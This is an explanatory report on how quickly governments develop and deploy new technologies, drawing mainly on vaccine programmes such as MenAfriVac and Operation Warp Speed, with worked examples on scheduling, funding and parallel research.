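# How Fast Governments Can Develop and Deploy New Technologies

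## What does a government have to do to bring a new technology into use?

Governments help bring a new technology into use when private firms alone would deliver it too late or not at all. The time this takes varies greatly. In 2020 the United States vaccinated the first people outside trials seven months after announcing Operation Warp Speed, its programme to fund, buy and distribute Covid vaccines. A much more typical case is a meningitis vaccine for Africa, which came into mass use about fourteen years after the epidemic that prompted it. Speed now matters for artificial intelligence too, because its capabilities change within months and governments have to respond to them.

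Much of the evidence on government speed concerns medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests for health emergencies. They are a good starting point because companies, regulators and health agencies record the date of nearly every step.

### The steps and who controls them

Most technologies pass through roughly the same steps between the first sign of a need and everyday use. For a vaccine they look like this:

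| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the need | Doctors and laboratories detect an outbreak and identify its cause | Local and national health authorities, with the World Health Organization (WHO) |
| Deciding to act | Someone with authority makes a vaccine a priority | Ministers or a head of government, sometimes acting through WHO |
| Finding money | Funders commit money to research, trials, factories or doses | The legislature, then the agency that spends the budget; sometimes a foundation |
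| Research and development | Scientists choose a candidate and try it in cells and animals | Companies, universities and public laboratories |
| Testing | Volunteers receive the candidate in a series of trials | The developer, under the regulator's rules |
| Approval | Officials review the trial results and the manufacturing process | The company chooses when to apply; the regulator decides |
| Manufacture | Factories scale up and release doses | The company and its suppliers |
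| Distribution and uptake | Doses reach clinics and people accept them | National and local health authorities, pharmacies and the public |

No single office controls every step, which limits what an order from the top can achieve. A president can tell a health department to pay for a vaccine trial. But in the United States the manufacturer decides whether and when to seek permission for its vaccine, according to *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines Explained* from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, and nobody can order the public to turn up for vaccination.

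The steps also overlap. Some manufacturing always happens during development, according to *Vaccine Development*, a guide from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The FDA reviews the production process along with the trial results, so the manufacturer must have that process in place before the review.

### The ten-year vaccine

Testing takes most of the time. In a phase 1 trial, usually fewer than 100 healthy volunteers receive rising doses of a vaccine so that researchers can look for harm. Phase 2 enrolls a few dozen to several hundred people and gives a first indication of whether the vaccine works and what its common side effects are. Phase 3 enrolls hundreds or thousands of volunteers, or tens of thousands in the case of the Covid vaccines. A large trial that tests whether a product works is called an efficacy trial, and it is usually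 phase 3 or a combined phase 2/3.

Testing a vaccine's efficacy is slow because researchers must wait for people to fall ill. They compare the number of cases in the vaccinated and placebo groups, and if the disease is rare or sporadic, the cases take years to accumulate. The Sabin Vaccine Institute's *Why Do Vaccines Take So Long to Develop?* gives three to four years for phase 3, plus one or two more to analyse the data.

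The familiar figure of ten years to develop a vaccine has a reasonably solid source. *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (Pronker, Weenen and colleagues, 2013) covers 605 vaccine candidates in development between 1998 and 2009. The average candidate needed 10.71 years: 1.5 in preclinical work, about 8 in the three trial phases and 1.2 in regulatory review. Candidates entering preclinical work had only a 6% chance of reaching the market.

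Vaccine timelines vary widely around that average. The standard deviations in the study are nearly as large as the averages. The calculation also assumes that phases never overlap. By the count in *From Bench to the Clinic*, the mumps vaccine took four years, rotavirus fifteen and varicella (chickenpox) twenty-eight. Ten years is a fair guess for a vaccine if nothing else is known about it.

### One vaccine, from epidemic to injection

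MenAfriVac, the African meningitis vaccine, went through all the steps from development to use at roughly the ordinary pace. It targeted group A meningococcus, a bacterium that had caused epidemics in sub-Saharan Africa for more than a century. The epidemic of 1996 and 1997 caused 250,000 cases and 25,000 deaths, according to *From Epidemic Meningitis Vaccines for Africa to the Meningitis Vaccine Project* (Aguado, Jodar and colleagues, 2015). Existing vaccines did not protect children under two or give lasting immunity, and they often reached health workers after an epidemic had ended. Delegates from 26 health ministries met in Burkina Faso, called the disease a public health emergency and asked WHO for help.

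Noticing the need took little time, but finding money took until 2001. WHO first asked vaccine companies about their plans, but the companies chose to work on a different strain, group C, which mattered in richer countries. WHO then commissioned a costing study, held consultations and found a partner in PATH, a non-profit organisation in Seattle. In mid-2001 the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation gave WHO and PATH $70 million for a ten-year Meningitis Vaccine Project. By then, five years after the epidemic began, nobody had agreed to make the vaccine.

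The Meningitis Vaccine Project expected to hire a large multinational company. Two made proposals at about $2.00 a dose, but African health officials had asked for less than $0.50 because they doubted that their countries could keep buying at a higher price. Talks collapsed in mid-2002, according to *The Evolution of the Meningitis Vaccine Project* (Tiffay, Jodar and colleagues, 2015). The project then turned to the Serum Institute of India, a private company that already supplied cheap vaccines to UN agencies.

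A European biotech firm had agreed to provide the conjugation method, the chemistry that joins the bacterium's sugar coating to a protein so that the immune system remembers the coating. The firm withdrew after almost a year, and no health ministry had any power over it. The project licensed another method from FDA scientists in the United States at negligible cost, but the change delayed the work by a year.

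Human trials began in India in 2005 and continued there and in Africa. Specialists already accepted a blood test for bacteria-killing antibodies as evidence of protection, so researchers did not have to wait to see whether volunteers caught meningitis. Many vaccines have no such accepted test.

The Serum Institute applied for a licence for its group A meningococcal vaccine in April 2009. It had begun making the sugar component in Pune, but the trial doses contained material from Amsterdam. Kulkarni, Socquet and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company, report in *Challenges and Opportunities While Developing a Group A Meningococcal Conjugate Vaccine* (2015) that laboratory tests found no difference between the two. India's regulator still wanted new animal studies and another clinical trial. Once it had the animal results, it licensed the vaccine on 24 December 2009, for use in Africa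 only.

WHO added its own endorsement, called prequalification, in June 2010. UN agencies rely on this quality check when they buy. Mass vaccination began that December in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger and reached almost 20 million people by the end of the month, according to *A Vaccine Meets Its Promise* (Sambo, Chan and colleagues, 2015).

### Tools for paying and for going faster

Governments support new products with push funding and pull funding, and the collapse of the talks in 2002 illustrates the difference. Push funding is money for research, trials or factories that the developer receives whether or not the product succeeds. The roughly $37 million that the project spent on MenAfriVac's trials was push funding. Pull funding is money that a funder promises if the product succeeds, such as a guaranteed purchase. OHE (2020), a health economics research group in London, says push incentives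 reduce a developer's costs, while pull incentives guarantee some combination of prices, volumes and revenues. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, credits pull financing with helping to produce a pneumococcal vaccine for developing countries that has saved an estimated half a million lives.

The multinationals were offered money to develop the vaccine but declined, because a cheap vaccine would have earned them little and tied up staff they wanted for other projects. They had also warned that their price would rise steeply if buyers took fewer than 25 million doses a year. A purchase guarantee removes that risk, though it might not have closed a fourfold gap in price.

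The most common form of pull is an advance purchase agreement, a contract to buy a product before a regulator has approved it or a factory has made it. Several governments signed such contracts for pandemic influenza vaccine, and manufacturers expanded their factories in response, as Pronker and colleagues note. Large programmes combine push and pull funding. In *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, Robertson and Wu (2023) list the US health department's commitments to the biotech company Moderna: up to $483 million for early trials, another $472 million for late ones, and up to $1.5 billion to make and deliver 100 million doses. They classify all three as pull, but the first two paid for trials, so they count as push as defined here.

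Besides money, a platform technology can shorten the wait. This is a production method that developers can adapt to a new target without starting over. Messenger RNA (mRNA) is the best-known example. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for a piece of the virus, and the maker rewrites those instructions to target another virus. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that some Covid vaccine companies could also rely on data from earlier vaccines on the same platform.

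Emergency use authorization shortens the approval step in the US by allowing the use of an unlicensed medical product during a declared emergency. Once the health secretary has made the declaration, the FDA may authorize a product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, if its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and if no adequate approved alternative is available. The FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines on this basis in December 2020, and expected both companies to continue their trials and apply for a full licence.

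### When does the clock start and stop?

Any statement about speed depends on two choices, which people often leave unstated. For example, a vaccine is commonly estimated to need ten to fifteen years. *The Promises of Speeding Up* counts those years from the discovery of the pathogen, *The COVID-19 Vaccines* from preclinical trials, and *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* from the start of clinical trials. These can hardly all be right, because preclinical safety work alone can take two to six years by the Sabin Vaccine Institute's estimate.

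The same programme can look fast or slow in this way without anyone getting a date wrong:

| Vaccine | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid, United States | Operation Warp Speed announced, May 2020 | First authorizations and doses, December 2020 | 7 months |
| Covid, United States | Chinese scientists share the virus's genetic sequence, January 2020 | First authorizations and doses, December 2020 | 11 months |
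| MenAfriVac | Indian licence, December 2009 | First mass campaigns, December 2010 | 1 year |
| MenAfriVac | Gates Foundation grant, mid-2001 | First mass campaigns, December 2010 | 9½ years |
| MenAfriVac | Epidemic, 1996 | 217 million people vaccinated in 15 countries, end of 2014 | 18 years |

A health minister could truthfully say that MenAfriVac succeeded in one year or in eighteen, depending on when the count starts and ends. The time from launch to first dose is a sensible measure of how well officials ran a programme. But for the people at risk, the time that matters runs from the first warning until most of them are protected, because they keep falling ill throughout.

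The seven-month figure for Covid vaccines leaves out earlier development and the time needed to supply most of the doses. Companies were at work well before May 2020, and the key ideas behind mRNA vaccines came from many decades of research, as Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* (2022) points out. Operation Warp Speed aimed for 300 million doses, but by 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million, enough to give two doses to about a tenth of the US population.

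This does less than one might expect to weaken the claim, made in the opening lines of *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, that the programme cut ten years to ten months. The ten-year average also omits early research, and Pronker and colleagues say that counting it would make their timeline longer still. The endpoints are less comparable, because the ten years run to a full licence and the ten months only to an emergency authorization.

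Measuring only the time to approval also leaves out a long wait in poorer countries. Luthra, Zimmermann Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing vaccine introduction and uptake timelines in Gavi-supported countries*, studied vaccines that Gavi, an international alliance, helps lower-income countries to introduce. The median time from a vaccine's first licence anywhere to its first use in one of those countries was 5.4 years. MenAfriVac's campaigns had the shortest wait, 0.6 years by their dates but nearly a year by those in Kulkarni and colleagues.

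### Building, spreading and making rules

"Fast" can also refer to either of two jobs, building a new technology or spreading an existing one. D'Souza and colleagues apply this distinction to US history. They class the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Operation Warp Speed as innovation missions, which develop something for the first time. They class the transcontinental railroad, the interstate highways and the repair of computers before the year 2000 as infrastructure missions, which applied existing technology across the country. Their list is loose, and they compiled it with a chatbot's help and call it subjective, but the distinction is sound. MenAfriVac needed both kinds of work. It took eight and a half years to get from grant to licence, and then years of campaigns in one country after another.

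Making rules for a technology is a separate job that needs no factory or efficacy trial, and the legislature or agency in charge can in principle finish it as soon as it agrees on a text. Making rules early can also speed up building and spreading the technology later. Until 2013, the US health secretary had to formally determine that there was a public health emergency before clearing the way for emergency authorizations. That year, seven years before Covid, Congress let the secretary act on a significant potential for an emergency instead, according to *Public Health Emergency Determinations to Support an Emergency Use Authorization* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

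How well a government does one of these jobs is weak evidence of how well it does another. The "pacing problem" is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. That claim is about making rules, so a vaccine in seven months does little to refute it.

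## Where does the time go, and what does it cost to save it?

The MenAfriVac vaccine project lost a year when a European biotech firm withdrew, because human trials could not begin without a way to join the vaccine's sugar to its protein. A setback elsewhere might not have delayed the project, if the work affected was already waiting for something slower. A delay holds up the whole project only if it lengthens the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. The length of that path is the shortest time in which the project can finish.

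In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) separated two jobs that planners used to do together. They first listed the activities and their required order, and only then set dates. According to their own history, *The origins of CPM*, the method came out of a project at the chemical company DuPont that ran from December 1956 to February 1959.

Here is an illustrative vaccine, with invented durations:

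| Step | Months | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Early trials | 6 | Nothing |
| Efficacy trial | 8 | Early trials |
| Remaining regulatory review | 1 | Efficacy trial |
| Building the factory | 12 | Nothing, if someone will take the risk |
| Delivery | 3 | Approval and a working factory |

A cautious company finishes the trials and review, which take 15 months, before it builds the factory, which takes 12. Delivery takes another 3 months, for a total of 30. If the company instead starts the factory on day one, delivery can begin when both the review and the factory are finished, so the total is max(15, 12) + 3 = 18 months.

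Building the factory in nine months would now save no time, because the trials take longer. The factory has three months of float, which GAO's *Ten Best Practices* defines as the time an activity can slip before it delays what follows. Cutting the efficacy trial from eight months to four would finish the programme only three months sooner, because the factory would then take longer than the trials.

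eCampusOntario's *Advanced Scheduling Techniques* points out that durations are uncertain, especially for steps outside the owner's control, such as regulatory approval. Suppose the factory is equally likely to take 6 or 18 months. The average is still 12, but there is now a 50% chance that the vaccine has to wait three months for the factory, so the expected total rises from 18 months to 19½. Making the factory's schedule more predictable can therefore save time even when shortening it would not.

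### The price of starting early

Starting to build the factory on day one saves 12 months, but the vaccine may fail. Suppose the factory costs $1 billion and has no other use, and the vaccine has a 30% chance of success. A company that waits for approval builds only if the vaccine works, so its expected spending is $0.3 billion. A company that starts at once spends the full $1 billion, so at-risk manufacturing adds $0.7 billion in expected cost.

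Building early saves 12 months only if the vaccine works, so the expected saving is 0.3 × 12, or 3.6 months. Dividing $0.7 billion by 3.6 gives about $194 million per month saved. If a month's delay costs society more than that, building early is better than waiting for approval.

There is also a middle course, which is to build once the early trials have gone well. Suppose half of such vaccines pass their early trials and 60% of those go on to succeed, which keeps the overall odds at 30%:

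| Factory starts | Total time if the vaccine works | Expected spending on the factory |
|---|---|---|
| After approval | 30 months | $0.3 billion |
| After successful early trials | 21 months | $0.5 billion |
| On day one | 18 months | $1.0 billion |

The middle course, starting after the early trials, saves nine of the twelve months for $0.2 billion, which is worthwhile if delay costs more than about $74 million a month. Starting on day one saves the other three months for a further $0.5 billion, which is worthwhile only if delay costs more than about $556 million a month. If delay costs $300 million a month, the company should therefore wait for the early trials, though starting on day one would still be better than waiting for approval.

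A factory for a platform technology may be able to switch to another product, in which case failure wastes less than the full $1 billion. But starting early can backfire if the design or production process is still changing. India's regulator wanted new studies of MenAfriVac because the trial doses contained material from a different site. RAND's *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition* cautions defence planners that parallel development does not suit every project, and that they must know which key subsystems are immature and manage how the parts fit together.

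### What a month was worth in the pandemic

Covid easily cleared all of these thresholds, even though vaccines could avert only part of the losses. According to D'Souza and colleagues, forecasts early in the pandemic implied that the United States would lose $26 billion a day. At that rate, the country would lose $194 million about every eleven minutes.

*Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) works through a simple global case. The pandemic costs the world $1 trillion a month for two years. A vaccine is approved at the start, and factories take three months to prepare, then supply enough doses to vaccinate 70% of the world over the remaining 21 months. Harm falls as coverage rises, and falls faster if the most vulnerable people are vaccinated first. This schedule avoids $14 trillion of harm. Building the factories during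 the trials starts vaccination three months earlier and avoids another $3 trillion. Also doubling the number of factories avoids $3.5 trillion more, because the campaign then takes 10½ months instead of 21.

Whenever doses are the bottleneck, more capacity speeds up vaccination, and the people at the back of the queue gain the most. If vaccinating everyone would take a year, doubling capacity saves two weeks for someone a month into the queue and six months for the last person.

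Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, made a more detailed estimate that takes account of how countries had divided up the supply. A course here means all the doses one person needs, and the benefits run over 24 months:

| Yearly capacity (billion courses) | Global benefit | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.5 trillion | 66 |
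| 2 | $15.0 trillion | 34 |
| 3 | $17.4 trillion | 23 |
| 4 | $18.8 trillion | 18 |
| 5 | $19.7 trillion | 14 |

One estimate assumes that the world could make about 3 billion courses of Covid vaccine a year in early 2021, and puts the benefit at more than $5,800 per course of yearly capacity. Capacity for another billion courses a year would have been worth $989 per course if the factories had opened that April, and $576 if they had opened in July. Manufacturers were charging between $6 and $40 per course.

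These figures depend on some generous assumptions. The harm of $1 trillion a month is double the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output, to allow for damage to health and schooling. The simple case also assumes that the pandemic ends at 70% coverage, a target that epidemiologists dropped when new variants spread more easily among vaccinated people. The value of a factory also falls quickly once doses stop being scarce. *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that manufacturers had made 11 billion doses by the end of 2021, and that the pace of vaccination in developing countries then depended on health systems' capacity to deliver them. A factory that opened in 2022 would have saved very little time. Even if the estimates for early 2021 were ten times too high, though, the extra capacity would have been worth more than anyone was paying for it.

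### Why companies do not build early unprompted

A vaccine company usually earns the same price for a dose no matter when it delivers. In an example by Budish and Snyder (2021) that Athey and colleagues retell, a firm has a contract to vaccinate a billion people at $40 each. It earns $40 billion whether it takes a month or a year, but finishing in a month requires twelve times the capacity, so the firm does better by building less and delivering slowly.

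Deadlines only partly prevent delays. By the agreed date, AstraZeneca had delivered only a third of the 300 million doses it owed the European Union. The EU asked a court to impose a penalty of €10 per dose for every day of delay. The judge relaxed the deadline and capped the penalty at €10 per dose in total, far below the cost of a stalled vaccination campaign.

Castillo and colleagues recommend that governments contract for factory capacity instead of a set number of doses. A country that buys doses may be at the back of a queue, and any clause that moves it forward pushes another country back. New capacity makes the whole queue move faster, but only if suppliers of glass vials, bioreactors and other inputs can also expand their output. Otherwise governments compete for the same inputs.

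How a government pays also affects the cost of speed. Push funding, which covers firms' costs directly, is the cheaper way to bring in projects that are unlikely to succeed. D'Souza and colleagues imagine two firms that each need $1 billion up front, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 10% chance. If the government pays only for success, the second firm must be promised $10 billion to break even. If the government has to offer both firms the same terms, it should expect to pay $6 billion in total. Push funding for both would cost $2 billion.

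But firms with none of their own money at stake may inflate their costs or keep hopeless projects going. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest that the government cover about 85% of the cost of capacity and let successful firms recover the rest through a bonus price. Governments can also halve the dose or delay the second one, which increases supply much as building more factories would, if the vaccine still works well enough.

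### Several candidates at once

A factory built early is no use if its vaccine fails. Backing several candidates at once guards against having to start again. If each candidate takes a year, trying four takes four years in sequence but only one in parallel.

How much this reduces the risk of failure depends on whether the candidates are likely to fail together. D'Souza and colleagues work through a choice of four vaccines using odds from Athey and colleagues, in whose model a candidate must clear four hurdles. A Covid vaccine has a 90% chance of being possible at all. If it is, a given technology has an 80% chance of working, and the particular version of that technology also has an 80% chance. A candidate already in phase 3 then has a 50% chance of clearing its remaining problems. Multiplying these gives the candidate a 28.8% chance of success. For mRNA, which no licensed vaccine had used,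 the technology's chance drops to 60% and the candidate's overall chance to 21.6%.

The four candidates with the best individual odds were three inactivated-virus vaccines, which contain killed virus, and one viral-vector vaccine, which uses a different virus to carry genetic instructions. The chance that at least one works comes out as follows:

| Four candidates | Chance of at least one success |
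|---|---|
| The best four, if their failures were independent | 74.3% |
| The same four, allowing for shared technology | 63.1% |
| One inactivated-virus vaccine replaced by an mRNA vaccine | 65.8% |

The top figure is 1 − 0.712⁴, since each candidate has a 71.2% chance of failing. It is too high because three of the four use killed virus, and a problem with that technology would make all three fail. Replacing one of the three with the mRNA vaccine lowers the average quality of the portfolio but raises the chance that at least one candidate succeeds. The gain is 2.7 percentage points, which is worth $27 billion if having a vaccine is worth $1 trillion. By comparison, Operation Warp Speed spent about $18 billion on all six of its candidates.

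It is less clear how many candidates a government should back. Athey and colleagues estimate that backing five gives a 71% chance of success at an expected cost of $53 billion, and backing fifteen gives 86% at $177 billion. The additional ten pay for themselves if getting vaccines three months sooner is worth at least $825 billion. Athey and colleagues find that it is, but they count the benefit to the whole world. D'Souza and colleagues put the benefit to the United States at $390 billion with the capacity it built, or $560 billion with about twice as much. Both figures are below $825 billion, so a US government that counted only the benefit to its own citizens would not have gone from five candidates to fifteen. Large portfolios do better in a refined version of the model, which builds less capacity for weaker candidates. In that version, the best portfolio for the United States has 27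 candidates, with an expected cost of $55.5 billion and an expected benefit of $301.7 billion.

The model's odds of success may have been too low. Five of Operation Warp Speed's six candidates won authorization in the United States or a similar status in Europe. Even assuming that neither Covid nor any of the technologies would pose a problem, the model gave each phase 3 candidate a 50% chance, so five or more of the six would succeed only about one time in nine. If the true odds were better, a government would need fewer candidates. Athey and colleagues raise this possibility, and also report that half the recommended American budget would have secured 91% of the net benefit. The exact number of candidates seems to matter less than having several that can fail for different reasons.

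### The last months cost the most

The economics of parallel research dates back to Cold War weapons development. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) advised the US Air Force to run competing projects while development was still early and cheap. The case was strongest when the technical advance was large, nobody knew which design was best and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

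Richard Nelson published a fuller model in 1961. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells his example, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and testing it shows whether the design is good. There is a 40% chance that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance that it is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. If the Air Force builds two prototypes at once, it can pick the better design, and the expected cost and time both fall.

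That makes it look as if speed can be free. But Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, noticed that Nelson had left out a slower and cheaper plan, which is to build one prototype and begin another only if the design turns out to be poor:

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |
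| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two prototypes at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three prototypes at once | $91 million | 46 months |

Building a single prototype and hoping it works is a poor plan for both time and cost, but among the other plans, the faster ones always cost more.

Scherer also showed that saving time tends to cost more as a project gets faster. If a problem has ten possible approaches, each with a 20% chance of working, there is an 89% chance that at least one will work. Researchers who try them one at a time may need ten rounds, but they can stop at the first success, so by Scherer's formula they can expect to pay for about 4.5 approaches. If they try five at a time, they finish within two rounds and can expect to pay for about 6.6. If they try all ten at once, they finish in one round and pay for ten. Cutting the maximum from ten rounds to two therefore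 adds the cost of about two approaches, while cutting it from two to one adds the cost of more than three.

General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted to economists in the early 1960s that the fastest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer allows that speeding up a very slow project can save money, because overheads accumulate for as long as the project lasts. Running approaches in parallel can also save money, as when several vaccine trials share one placebo group. But researchers who try approaches one at a time can learn from each failure, and they lose that chance if they try them all at once.

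The right speed depends on what the result is worth. The greater the benefits from success, the more approaches Scherer would run at the same time. When the benefits are modest, it makes sense to go slowly and stop at the first success, so a slow government programme is not necessarily badly run. Trying everything at once can be excessive even for a valuable result. In Scherer's later calculations, splitting the work into two rounds earned substantially more than a single round, and further rounds added little.

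### What money cannot shorten

Money can often remove only some of a delay, although all these calculations assume that a funder can buy time at some price. An efficacy trial, for example, has to wait for people to catch the disease. Suppose a trial needs 150 cases among 15,000 people on placebo. It takes two months if one person in 200 falls ill each month, but twenty months if only one in 2,000 does. A funder can pay for more volunteers, or for sites where the disease is more common, but if the outbreak dies down, the trial may never record enough cases to produce a result.

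The time the immune system needs is even harder to shorten. If a vaccine requires two doses four weeks apart and the response takes another two weeks to build, no volunteer is fully protected until six weeks after the first dose. Enrolling ten times as many people doesn't shorten that wait, and it doesn't make a side effect that takes months to develop appear any sooner.

Pfizer and Moderna struggled to meet their delivery dates partly because of workforce shortages, D'Souza and colleagues report, and the State Department sped up visas for technicians and engineers. Faster visas bring in existing experts, but training new ones takes longer, so a company that doubles its budget in a crisis cannot double its experienced staff in the same month. *Vaccine Preparedness for the Next Influenza Pandemic* recommends that regulators inspect manufacturing sites before a pandemic, so that inspections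 would not delay vaccines once one begins.

A crash programme also depends on science that already exists. During the Second World War an American commission developed the country's first licensed flu vaccine in under two years, building on research from the 1930s. Similar wartime efforts against anthrax and some other germs failed, according to D'Souza and colleagues, because scientists understood them less well.

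Spending more does not reliably win consent sooner either. Volunteers have to agree to join a trial, and the public has to accept the product afterwards. Officials can pay for clinics and information campaigns, but people who distrust officials may take a long time to persuade, and pressure can make the distrust worse. Surveys that Athey and colleagues cite found that people in some lower-income countries were more willing to take a Covid vaccine than people in some richer ones.

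## How did the United States get Covid vaccines in under a year?

The first vaccinations came 339 days after the release of the virus's genetic sequence, and more than a third of that time had passed when the United States announced Operation Warp Speed.

The dates below come mainly from GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) and from *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group* (Hall and Packard, 2022), an account by people who worked on the programme for the Defense Department.

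| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | The virus's genetic sequence becomes public |
| March | The first clinical trials begin |
| March and April | The health department makes its first awards to Janssen, Moderna and Sanofi |
| 15 May | The government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| July | Large efficacy trials begin; the government orders doses from Pfizer, Novavax and Sanofi |
| August to October | It orders doses from Moderna, Janssen and AstraZeneca |
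| 11 December | The FDA authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
| 14 December | Vaccination begins |
| 18 December | The FDA authorizes the Moderna vaccine |

### Leaders from two departments

Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), led the programme's science, and General Gustave Perna, an Army logistician, led its operations. Their team reported to Jared Kushner, a senior adviser to the president, and its board could make decisions without waiting for White House clearance, according to the Institute for Progress' *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023).

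The health department needed the Defense Department's contracting staff as well as its logistics help. Senior health officials said the pandemic had overwhelmed their own contracting staff, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021). By law, the health department could use flexible agreements only for research and development, while the Defense Department could also use them for production.

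Each vaccine had its own coordination team, with specialists from industry and government. Every agency except the FDA had to inform the team's leader before contacting the manufacturer. The team could then settle problems in daily calls, without starting new talks between agencies for each one.

Amanda Arnold interviewed senior officials in confidence for *Rules for Operating at Warp Speed*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A defence official told her that health experts had made policy by consensus during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, whereas Slaoui and Perna made the decisions themselves. Part of the speed came from leaving people out, including a body that Congress had created to coordinate the federal response to biological threats, which had no formal role in the programme. None of these accounts measures how many weeks the command structure saved, and much of the praise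 for it comes from people who worked in it.

### Six candidates on three technologies

Slaoui's team wanted vaccines that could enter phase 3 trials between July and November 2020, then have results and reach 100 million doses by mid-2021. It backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used mRNA. Janssen (part of Johnson & Johnson) and AstraZeneca used viral vectors. Novavax and Sanofi, working with GSK, used purified virus protein with an added ingredient to strengthen the immune response. Researchers did not have to grow the coronavirus for any of these vaccines, which saved time.

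Officials backed several technologies in case one failed, for the reasons set out in the portfolio calculation above. GAO describes the protein method as proven and the other two as new to licensed vaccines. Yet by late March 2021 the FDA had authorized three vaccines, all of which used the new technologies. Among the protein vaccine developers, Novavax had results from a British trial but none from its American one, and Sanofi had not started phase 3. If officials had insisted on a proven technology, they would have had no vaccine to distribute that winter.

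### Trials and factories at the same time

Companies normally finish one trial phase, study the results and then plan the next, partly to avoid paying for a large trial of a poor vaccine. During the pandemic, every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before completing phase 1, though all of them first collected early safety and antibody data from small groups.

One company told GAO that it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data, but spent three weeks for its Covid vaccine. The Institute for Progress describes both figures as FDA review times and applies them to the programme's vaccines in general. GAO's version is closer to the source, so the saving of about five months may not apply to the other companies.

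At least half of the companies also began human trials before finishing certain animal studies. They ran the studies alongside the trials or relied on data from earlier vaccines on the same platform. One company already had more than ten animal toxicology studies of its platform and decided it did not need separate ones for its Covid vaccine.

The government helped make the trials large so that enough Covid cases would accumulate sooner. It prepared 61 trial sites under an existing Army logistics contract, and five phase 3 trials enrolled more than 160,000 volunteers, according to Hall and Packard.

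To save time, one company did not look for the smallest effective dose. It accepted that it might give people more than they needed and so use up scarce vaccine.

The companies were already manufacturing. Paul Mango, a health department official who worked on the programme, told Fierce Pharma that 27 facilities had to expand or start from scratch. When a Swiss supplier offered to ship 2,000-litre production vats in six weeks, Perna sent military aircraft the next day. The Army Corps of Engineers supported $1.2 billion of supply-chain construction and helped companies get local permits. By January 2021 five of the six companies had begun large-scale production, although only two had permission to supply the public.

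### Two ways to pay: Moderna and Pfizer

The government ordered 100 million doses from each company before knowing whether any of the vaccines worked. GAO lists the terms:

| Company | Order | Value | When the government would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | July 2020 | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after FDA authorization or licence |
| Novavax | July 2020 | $1.6 billion | At agreed milestones |
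| Sanofi | July 2020 | $1.8 billion | At agreed milestones |
| Moderna | August 2020 | $1.2 billion | At agreed milestones |
| Janssen | August 2020 | $1.0 billion | At agreed milestones |
| AstraZeneca | October 2020 | $1.2 billion | At agreed milestones |

Pfizer's contract was almost pure pull funding. The company paid for its own development and would have received nothing from the government if its vaccine had failed. Moderna was much smaller and could not take that risk. In April 2020 the health department awarded it $430 million in push funding for trials and other development work. The August order paid Moderna as it met milestones, before any authorization, so that it had cash to keep working.

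The government committed about as much per dose to Moderna's vaccine as to Pfizer's, once funding for Moderna's trials is included. Moderna's first 100 million doses cost $12.25 each plus a $3 bonus, and the next 200 million cost $16.50 each. The government also committed up to $955 million to Moderna's trials, which brought the total to about $5.8 billion for 300 million doses, or $19 each. Pfizer's price started at $19.50 a dose, and its first 300 million doses cost just under $6 billion, or $20 each.

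The price was therefore about the same. The contracts differed more in who would lose money if the vaccine failed, and in what officials could see and control. The other five companies agreed to two terms that Pfizer did not. They let officials into their factories, where military officers tracked supplies and reported problems, and they allowed the government to have another firm make their vaccine if they stopped making it.

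Moderna's contract included a bonus if its vaccine was authorized by 31 January 2021. Few contracts pay for speed in this way, but the bonus did not depend on when doses were delivered, and the programme fell behind on delivery.

### Contracts in weeks, and what they cost in accountability

The government made most of its vaccine deals through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from ordinary federal purchasing rules and let the two sides negotiate terms from scratch. The guide to these agreements is 53 pages long, while the ordinary rules run to 1,988 pages by Arnold's count.

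The six vaccine agreements that followed a Covid solicitation took a median of 54 days from solicitation to award, according to the Government Accountability Office. An earlier sample of 11 Defense Department agreements took a median of nearly ten months. Both groups were other transaction agreements, so the type of contract probably doesn't explain the difference, though the samples are small.

Officials also saved time on contracting. They added Covid projects to existing agreements, and let Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca start work two to five months before the terms were final. That March, Congress had also allowed lower-ranking officials to approve large deals and the Defense Department to notify Congress after an award instead of 30 days before.

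The government ordered Moderna's vaccine under an ordinary procurement contract, and the FDA authorized it only a week after Pfizer's. Flexible agreements were evidently useful, but a determined buyer could also move quickly under the normal rules.

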